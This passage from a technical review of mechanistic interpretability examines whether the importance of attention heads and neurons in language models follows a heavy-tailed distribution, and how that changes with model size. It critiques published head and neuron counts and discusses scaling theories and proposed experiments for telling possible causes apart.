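*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also claims that about 17–19% of a model's heads do specialised work, whatever the model's size. If this were true, concentration by this measure would not change with size.

To find specialised heads, the study first measured how much each head's output varies with the text. It collected the head's output on 2,000 sequences in a matrix $M$ and calculated the effective number of directions in which the outputs vary:

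$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $M$. A head that writes nearly the same vector every time scores about 1. The study ranked the heads by this number, added up over training, and then checked whether each of the top heads had a selectivity of at least 30 for one of six patterns, such as attending to the previous token or to the current one.

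| Model | Heads in the model | Heads checked | Heads with a clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 144 | 30 (20.8%) | 28 (19.4%) |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 30 (20.8%) | 27 (18.8%) |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80 (20.8%) | 65 (16.9%) |

The study checked only the top 20.8% of heads in each model, so it could not have found a larger share to be specialised. Most of the heads near the top of the ranking had a clear pattern, so the results are close to that limit. If the study had stopped after the top 15 heads in the smallest model, all of which had a clear pattern, it would have found that 10% of that model's heads were specialised.

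Checking every head would give much higher figures. One of the six patterns is attending to the first token, which usually means the head is using an attention sink. According to the same study, at least 70% of all heads in Pythia-410M fit this pattern at the standard threshold. In the GPT-2-style model, 20% do. None of those heads are among the 28 in the table, so together about 40% of that model's heads have a clear pattern. The share therefore differs between the two models when every head is counted.

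If attending to a sink doesn't count as specialised work, the sink heads in the table should be excluded too. The share without them falls from 19% in the GPT-2-style model to about 15% in Pythia-160M and 12% in Pythia-410M.

The study offers a second count as independent support. It counted the heads whose attention to the token to copy was higher than 99% of measurements made with random target tokens. These were 18.1% of heads in Pythia-160M and 18.5% in Pythia-410M, but 25.8% in Pythia-1B, 4.7% in OLMo-1B and 27.3% in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a billion of its 7 billion weights for each token. The last three models are similar in active size, yet their shares differ almost sixfold. The study reports that the share is not universal and suggests that it is stable within a model family, but Pythia-1B's share is well above those of the two smaller Pythia models.

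The range of sizes is also narrow. The study describes it as eightfold, but the three models in the table have between 124 million and 410 million weights, a factor of about 3.3. Better evidence is that the ranking of heads by output variation bends at a similar point in all three models, after 16% to 21% of the heads. This suggests that the rankings have a similar shape, but output variation doesn't measure how much the model depends on a head.

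### Heads that CLIP does better without

In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that they could remove a larger share of heads from larger versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They removed 31% of the heads from the smallest image encoder, 34% from the middle one and 40% from the largest. In a Chinese version of CLIP, the figures were 28%, 38% and 40%. They interpret this as evidence that larger models have more redundant heads.

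The three encoders have 144, 384 and 512 heads, so the number of heads that remained rose from about 99 to 253 and 307, although the share fell. The number and the share also moved in opposite directions in Pythia.

Lin and colleagues, however, looked for heads whose removal would improve the model, rather than idle heads. For each caption, they compared its similarity to the correct image with its similarity to the closest wrong one, and used a genetic algorithm to find the set of removals that increased the difference most. The algorithm starts with many candidate sets, then combines the best ones and makes random changes over up to 100 rounds. They "removed" a head by cutting its attention to the parts of the image to a tenth of its original value and shifting the rest to a summary token.

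Removing the heads raised the average score on a standard test of finding the right image for a caption, from 58.9 to 61.5 in the smallest model and from 66.8 to 68.7 in the largest. But on images of program code, calculations and Chinese text, the smallest model's average fell from 17.1 to 14.6, so at least some of the removed heads were useful for those images.

The method may also exaggerate the effect of size. If removing a head makes no difference, the algorithm's random changes will tend to leave it removed about half of the time. A model in which 80% of heads made no difference could then end up with 40% of its heads removed. A larger model also has many more combinations of heads to search, so random changes may affect the result more. Removing each selected head on its own, and counting only those whose removal clearly helps, would give a more reliable share.

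Removing heads one at a time from the smallest Chinese model shows that they differ in importance. The intact model's average score was 79.9. Removing the most harmful head raised it by 1.2 points, and removing the most useful one lowered it by 3.7. But Lin and colleagues don't report the same test for every head in the larger models, so we can't compare the distributions.

### Dead neurons in OPT

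An older result on neurons also suggests that larger models leave a greater share of their components unused. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion weights on a large and varied collection of text and recorded which MLP neurons were ever active. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% never were. These "dead" neurons were in the early part of the network, and larger models had more of them.

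OPT's neurons use the ReLU function, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. Ablating a dead neuron by setting its output to zero therefore changes nothing, so its importance on this text is zero. Many newer models use smoother functions that rarely output exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold to count dead neurons in them.

A neuron that looks dead may respond to something the test text didn't contain. Many of the active neurons in the early layers detected particular tokens or short phrases, and larger models had more of these detectors too. Some of the dead neurons could detect very rare phrases.

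Dead neurons raise most measures of concentration without affecting the tail. Suppose the importance of the active neurons in a layer follows an exponential distribution, which has a Gini coefficient of 0.5. If 70% of the layer is dead, the Gini coefficient of the whole layer is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$, and the top 1% of neurons' share of total importance rises from 5.6% to about 15%. But the largest scores still follow an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed.

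A layer can also have a large share of dead neurons and still have many active ones. Each layer of OPT-66B has 36,864 neurons, so if 70% were dead, about 11,000 would be active. A layer of OPT-125M has only 3,072 neurons.

### A fair comparison across sizes

To isolate the effect of size, a researcher would need models from one family that use the same kind of attention and were trained on the same data. Several training runs of each size would show how much the results vary by chance. The models should also perform about equally well on the task, and changes in loss are a better measure of importance than changes in accuracy.

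The units removed should also be comparable across models. In grouped-query attention, the researcher has to decide whether to remove one query head or a whole KV head. Even ordinary heads vary in size. A head in Pythia-1B has about eight times as many weights as one in Pythia-410M, so removing it is a much larger change. The researcher should replace the missing output in the same way in every model and test groups of heads as well as single ones, since redundancy may differ between model sizes.

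If the smaller model has 144 heads and the larger model has more, one can repeatedly draw 144 scores at random from the larger model, calculate each measure on each sample, and compare the results with those from the smaller model. This removes the effect of the number of heads and shows whether the distribution has changed. It doesn't show how many heads the larger model needs for a task, so the study should also report that count for the full model.

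Two pairs of Pythia models avoid this problem. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 384 heads, and Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B both have 1,024. The larger model in each pair has about 2.5 to 3.4 times as many weights as the smaller one. Scoring every head in the first pair would take only 768 ablations, and a researcher could then compare the shares of the top heads directly. Comparing the tails would still require scoring neurons, since 384 heads are too few.

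## What could produce a heavy tail of importance?

The influence of neurons in the last MLP of some models seems to have a heavy tail, although nobody has shown that it follows a power law. The tail could come from the data, if text requires some skills far more often than others. It could also come from training, if already useful components grow faster, or from the architecture, if many computations depend on a few shared parts. These causes may act together, but changing the text, the random starting weights or the network's design should have different effects depending on the cause.

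### Skills and their frequencies

In natural language, the $k$-th most common word appears about $1/k$ as often as the most common one, a pattern called Zipf's law. How often a model needs each skill to predict text might follow a similar pattern.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of model performance on this idea. They assume that models learn discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. The share of predictions that need quantum $k$ follows a power law in its rank:

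$$p_k = \frac{k^{-s}}{\sum_j j^{-s}}$$

In the simplest version, each prediction needs at most one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on it from $b$ to $a$. After a model has learned the first $n$ quanta, its average loss is

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k, \qquad L_n - a \propto n^{-(s-1)}$$

If every quantum requires the same number of weights, $n$ is proportional to the model's total number of weights $N$, and the avoidable part of the loss falls as $N^{-(s-1)}$. The average loss can therefore fall smoothly as models grow, even if each ability appears suddenly.

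Michaud and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to tell whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. They made the subtask frequencies follow a power law with $s = 1.4$. The loss on individual subtasks dropped suddenly, roughly from the most frequent subtask to the least, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but they had built the power law into the data.

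The evidence from natural language is weaker. The loss of the Pythia models fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, which implies $s = 1.083$. To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, assuming that they relied on the same quantum. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about 1.24, which they considered uncertain by 0.2 or more. This uncertainty is large because the loss exponent is $s-1$, so values of $s$ from 1.04 to 1.44 correspond to loss exponents from 0.04 to 0.44. On the artificial data, the method underestimated the slope, giving about 1.1 instead of the true 1.4.

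Measurements of text don't match the loss curves well either. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, uses estimates of how the information in a text grows with its length. These estimates imply $s = 1.25$, for which the quantization model predicts loss exponents of 0.25 for model size and 0.20 for data, but an early study of language models measured 0.076 and 0.095. Dębowski notes that the estimates come from text collections of very different sizes and that measured exponents vary greatly between studies.

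A power law in the loss also doesn't prove that there is one in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained models on random walks on graphs, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reports that their loss followed a power law even when the data had no explicit power-law structure. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law for learning times from exponentially distributed barriers.

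### Skills that build on one another

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for treating skills as independent contributions that add up. Michaud and colleagues had already acknowledged this limitation. They had also found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that most predictions use many quanta.

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory by letting the number of skills a model can learn grow as $N^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is at most 1 and reflects how efficiently the architecture uses its weights. The skills are still independent, and the loss exponent becomes $\gamma(s-1)$. The Pythia exponent of 0.083 would imply $s = 1.083$ if $\gamma$ were 1, but $s = 1.17$ if it were 0.5, so we can't infer how unequal the skills are from a loss curve alone. *Data-Constrained Language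 Model Pretraining* (2026) adds a limit set by the amount of unique text, since repeating text doesn't supply new rare skills.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) presents a theory in which skills can depend on each other. In this theory, a network next learns the skill with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity. Demand is the share of examples that require the skill, and conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given the skills the network already has. For example, a network that has learned to square a number can learn $x^8$ by squaring three times, which may be much easier than learning it directly.

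Minniti and colleagues derive the power law from how skills branch. Let $W(d)$ be the number of skills up to depth $d$ in the network of prerequisites, and $p(d)$ the typical demand at that depth. If $p(d)$ is proportional to $W(d)^{-s}$, demand follows a power law in rank. For example, if the number of skills doubles with each level while demand falls to a third, then $s = \ln 3/\ln 2 = 1.58$, although neither quantity follows a power law in depth. This derivation makes the power law easier to understand, but it assumes a relation between $p$ and $W$ that is close to the power law itself, so the theory still needs evidence that real skills branch this way. They tested it on artificial logic tasks and on a small transformer that writes numbers as English words, but not on ordinary text.

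### From skills to components

None of these theories predicts the importance of heads or neurons without a further assumption about how skills are distributed across a network's components.

In the simplest case, one component carries out each skill, all skills cost the same, and losing a skill always raises the loss by $b-a$ on the predictions that need it. Ablating component $k$ then raises the average loss by

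$$I_k = (b-a)\,p_k \propto k^{-s}$$

Importance therefore follows the same law as frequency, with a tail exponent of $1/s$. With $s = 1.5$ and 1,000 skills, the tail exponent is 0.67 and the top ten components hold

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{10} k^{-1.5}}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} k^{-1.5}} = \frac{1.995}{2.549} = 78\%$$

of the total importance. With $s = 1.083$, they would hold about 47%.

If rare skills reduce the loss more per use than common ones, importance is distributed a little more evenly. Michaud and colleagues consider a version in which each use of an unlearned skill, or "quantum", adds $-\ln p_k$ to the loss. With $s = 1.5$ and 1,000 skills, the most common skill is then about 31,600 times as frequent as the rarest, but only about 2,600 times as important.

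The slope of 1.84 that Liu reported for common tokens in the last MLP doesn't fit the simplest case, in which each neuron carries out one skill and capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights. The loss would then fall with an exponent of 0.84, about ten times the Pythia value. This mismatch suggests that one can't read the frequencies of skills directly from a ranking of neurons. It doesn't refute the quantization model, because Liu measured one layer and used absolute changes in loss.

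### How the tail can thin or vanish

The same 1,000 skills can produce very different distributions of importance. The table below keeps $s = 1.5$ and assumes that damage adds up, except in the last row.

| How the network assigns skills | Number of components | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One component for each skill | 1,000 | 78% |
| Ten separate components for each skill | 10,000 | 78% |
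| More components for common skills, in proportion to frequency | Any large number | 1% |
| Each skill spread over 100 randomly chosen components, which it shares with other skills | 1,000 | About 6% |
| Two interchangeable components for each skill | 2,000 | All scores are zero |

Spreading every skill over ten components doesn't change the tail exponent, because it divides every score by ten and repeats each one ten times. But if common skills get proportionally more components, their larger scores are split among more components, and every component has the same score.

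When components share skills, the tail has an upper limit. In the fourth row, no component can hold more than a hundredth of any skill, so none can exceed a hundredth of the total, or ten times the average score. Interchangeable components remove the tail from single-ablation scores, even though the skills are as unequal as before.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) give some evidence in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws* that networks assign more neurons to more important skills. They trained small networks to square two numbers, weighting the error on the first three times as heavily as the error on the second. The network used about 2.35 times as many neurons for the first number, and this ratio stayed about the same as the total number of neurons in use grew. The error on each task was roughly proportional to $1/N_i$, where $N_i$ is the number of neurons assigned to it.

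If removing a neuron moved the network along the $1/N_i$ loss curve, it would raise the weighted loss by about $w_i/N_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of task $i$. A neuron for the more heavily weighted task would be $3/2.35^2 = 0.54$ times as important as a neuron for the other task. If the neurons were divided to minimise the total loss, $w_i/N_i^2$ would be equal for all tasks, so every neuron would be equally important. However, the $1/N_i$ rule compares networks after training. Removing a neuron from a trained network could raise the loss by more than the rule predicts, because the remaining neurons haven't adapted to its absence.

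The assumption that every unit takes the same resources to learn may also be wrong. Minniti and colleagues found that, in the transformer that writes numbers as words, the units learned later tended to be used less often, and the updates for them involved more groups of MLP weights.

### Growth in proportion to present use

Components could become unequal even if all skills were equally common. Suppose that a component's contribution $x$ is the product of two weights, $u$ and $v$, and that raising $x$ lowers the loss at rate $g$. Gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, then gives

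$$\frac{du}{dt} = gv, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = gu, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = g(u^2+v^2)$$

If $u = v$, the last expression equals $2gx$, so the contribution grows at a rate proportional to its current size. Growth slows as the network learns the skill and $g$ approaches zero.

Proportional growth doesn't make components more unequal in relative terms if they all grow at the same rate. Two components with contributions of 1 and 2 might grow to 10 and 20, which is still a ratio of two. The ratios spread out when growth rates vary. If each step multiplies a component's contribution by a random factor $A_t$,

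$$\ln x_T = \ln x_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln A_t$$

$\log x_T$ is the sum of many independent terms, so it approaches a normal distribution, and $x_T$ approaches a log-normal distribution. For example, if each step multiplies the contribution by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, $\sigma$, the standard deviation of $\log x_T$, is 1.0 after 100 steps and 3.0 after 900. The log-normal distribution widens as training continues, so it looks more like a power law over a limited range.

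Multiplicative growth needs an extra condition to produce a true power law. One possibility is that growth stops at random. If a component grows as $e^{gt}$ and has the same chance $\lambda$ of stopping per unit of time, then

$$P(x > y) = P\left(t > \frac{\ln y}{g}\right) = y^{-\lambda/g}$$

so the tail exponent is $\lambda/g$. Another possibility is a floor that keeps weak components from disappearing while random growth and shrinkage continue. The tail exponent is then the positive value of $\alpha$ for which the average of $A^\alpha$ is 1. If each step multiplies the contribution by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, $\alpha$ is 1. In a neural network, weight decay could provide the shrinkage and gradient noise could act as a floor, but this is speculation.

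Some theoretical work supports the idea that an early lead matters. In a simplified model of attention, *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) shows how interference between heads lets the one with the best start gradually dominate. But if a single head dominates each task and the tasks are equally important, the heads split into an equally important group and an unused group, without a heavy tail.

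*LCA* (2019) divides the change in loss during training among a network's individual weights. The contributions were heavy-tailed, and a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter below 1, which is a stretched exponential rather than a power law, fit them better than a Gaussian. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports that connection weights approach a power law late in training. It attributes heavy-tailed connectivity to random redistribution combined with reinforcement of links between strongly correlated neurons. Neither paper measured the effect of removing a component from the finished network, so their evidence about component importance is indirect.

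Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning experiment throughout the training of a small translation model with eight heads in each layer. They concluded that training determines the important heads early, but not immediately. Proportional growth would explain this, but so would the data, since models tend to learn common skills first. An early lead also doesn't always last, since some heads in the Pythia models traded places. Optimisers that rescale updates, such as AdamW, would weaken the effect further.

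### Bottlenecks in the architecture

A component can also be important because many others depend on it, and this can produce a heavy tail even when all tasks are equally common. Suppose a network performs 512 equally common tasks, arranged as the ends of a branching tree. One component serves every task, two components in the next level each serve half of them, four each serve a quarter, and so on for ten levels. Removing a component breaks all the tasks it serves, so its importance score is proportional to the number of those tasks. Each time the score halves, the number of components with at least that score roughly doubles, which is a power law with a tail exponent of about 1. The top ten of the 1,023 components hold 34% of the summed scores.

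Real networks may not have so many levels of sharing. With only one level, a few shared parts would score very high and the rest would score similarly low, so importance would be concentrated without a heavy tail. The few neurons that maintain massive activations may be an example. First-layer components are another likely bottleneck. Grouped-query attention creates shared parts by design, and gates make it easy for a network to leave some heads nearly idle.

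The activation function also affects the lower end of the distribution of importance. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* analyses a simplified attention layer in which redundant heads keep adding noise unless the function that normalises attention suppresses them. Such heads would have negative importance if they aren't suppressed and almost none if they are.

The training data can also affect whether shared parts form. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on simple logic tasks and on compound tasks that could reuse a simple task's result, varying only how often the compound tasks appeared relative to the simple ones. When compound tasks appeared 1.1 times as often, the networks learned the simple tasks first. When they appeared 5 times as often, the networks learned most of the compound tasks first, apparently by finding direct solutions. These solutions don't need the shared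 part, so that part would be less important.

### Training text and the heads it shapes

A power law in one recent study may look like direct evidence about components, but it concerns the training text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training sample contributed to the development of particular attention heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. For a training sample $z$, the score is

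$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

where $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, $f$ measures how well the head performs its function, and $H$ describes how the loss curves as the head's weights change. The score estimates how much $f$ would change if the sample had slightly more weight in training.

Among samples with positive scores for an induction head, the top 10% contributed up to half of the total influence. Chen and colleagues describe the distribution as a power law with an exponent close to 3. The concentration isn't extreme, since an exponential distribution would give the top 10% a 33% share. A Pareto distribution over all the scores would give them only 32% if 3 is the density exponent, or 22% if it is the tail exponent. Both are well below half, so where the top 10% contributed about half, a power law with this exponent could describe only part of the distribution.

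Each score in this distribution measures how much one piece of text influenced the same head. Two heads could have identical lists of influential samples even if removing one did 100 times as much damage as removing the other. The result therefore doesn't measure how unequal the heads are in importance.

It does provide some evidence about how text produces components. Removing up to 10% of the training samples, chosen for their high influence, delayed or weakened the formation of the head, while removing random samples had little effect. The most influential samples contained repetitive material such as LaTeX and XML, and they influenced other induction heads about ten times as strongly as heads of other kinds. So the text seems to promote copying without determining which head does it. In Pythia-160M, some heads became weaker after an intervention while others became stronger, which is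 hard to explain if each skill belongs to one fixed component.

### Telling the causes apart

The table shows what each cause would predict if it acted alone.

| Experiment | Skill frequencies | Proportional growth | Bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make all skills equally common | Tail disappears | Tail remains | Tail remains |
| Train again from new random weights | The same skills matter, in different components | Different components win | High scores appear in the same parts of the network |
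| Strengthen a few random components early in training | Little lasting effect on the tail | These components end up near the top | Little lasting effect |
| Divide each score by its layer's average | Tail remains | Tail remains | Tail shrinks if the bottlenecks are whole layers |

The artificial data from Michaud and colleagues would suit the first experiment. A researcher could train networks with several values of $s$, including 0, which makes all subtasks equally common, and then ablate every neuron. If each subtask used one neuron, and that neuron's importance were proportional to the subtask's frequency, the tail exponent would be $1/s$. Counting the neurons that each subtask uses would show whether common subtasks get more of them.

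Checkpoints from training could be used to test whether proportional growth produces the tail. If it does, the average change in the logarithm of a component's importance should not depend on how important the component already is, and the spread of the logarithms should widen during training. Comparing models of different sizes would help show how skills are divided among components. If each skill has one component, a larger model should have additional components that are less important than those in the smaller model. If Song and colleagues are right, a larger model should instead have more neurons for every skill, and each neuron should be less important.

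An experiment also needs to vary the data and the architecture separately. *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2019) did this for gradient noise, the random variation in gradients between batches of data. It trained BERT with and without attention, each on Wikipedia and on random Gaussian input. The noise was heavy-tailed in every case except the model without attention on random input, so either attention or natural text was enough to produce a heavy tail.

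If importance behaves in the same way, the tail would remain after making all skills equally common in a transformer, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the data had nothing to do with it. To find that either cause is sufficient on its own, the researcher would have to compare all four combinations of the two causes, ablating every neuron in each.
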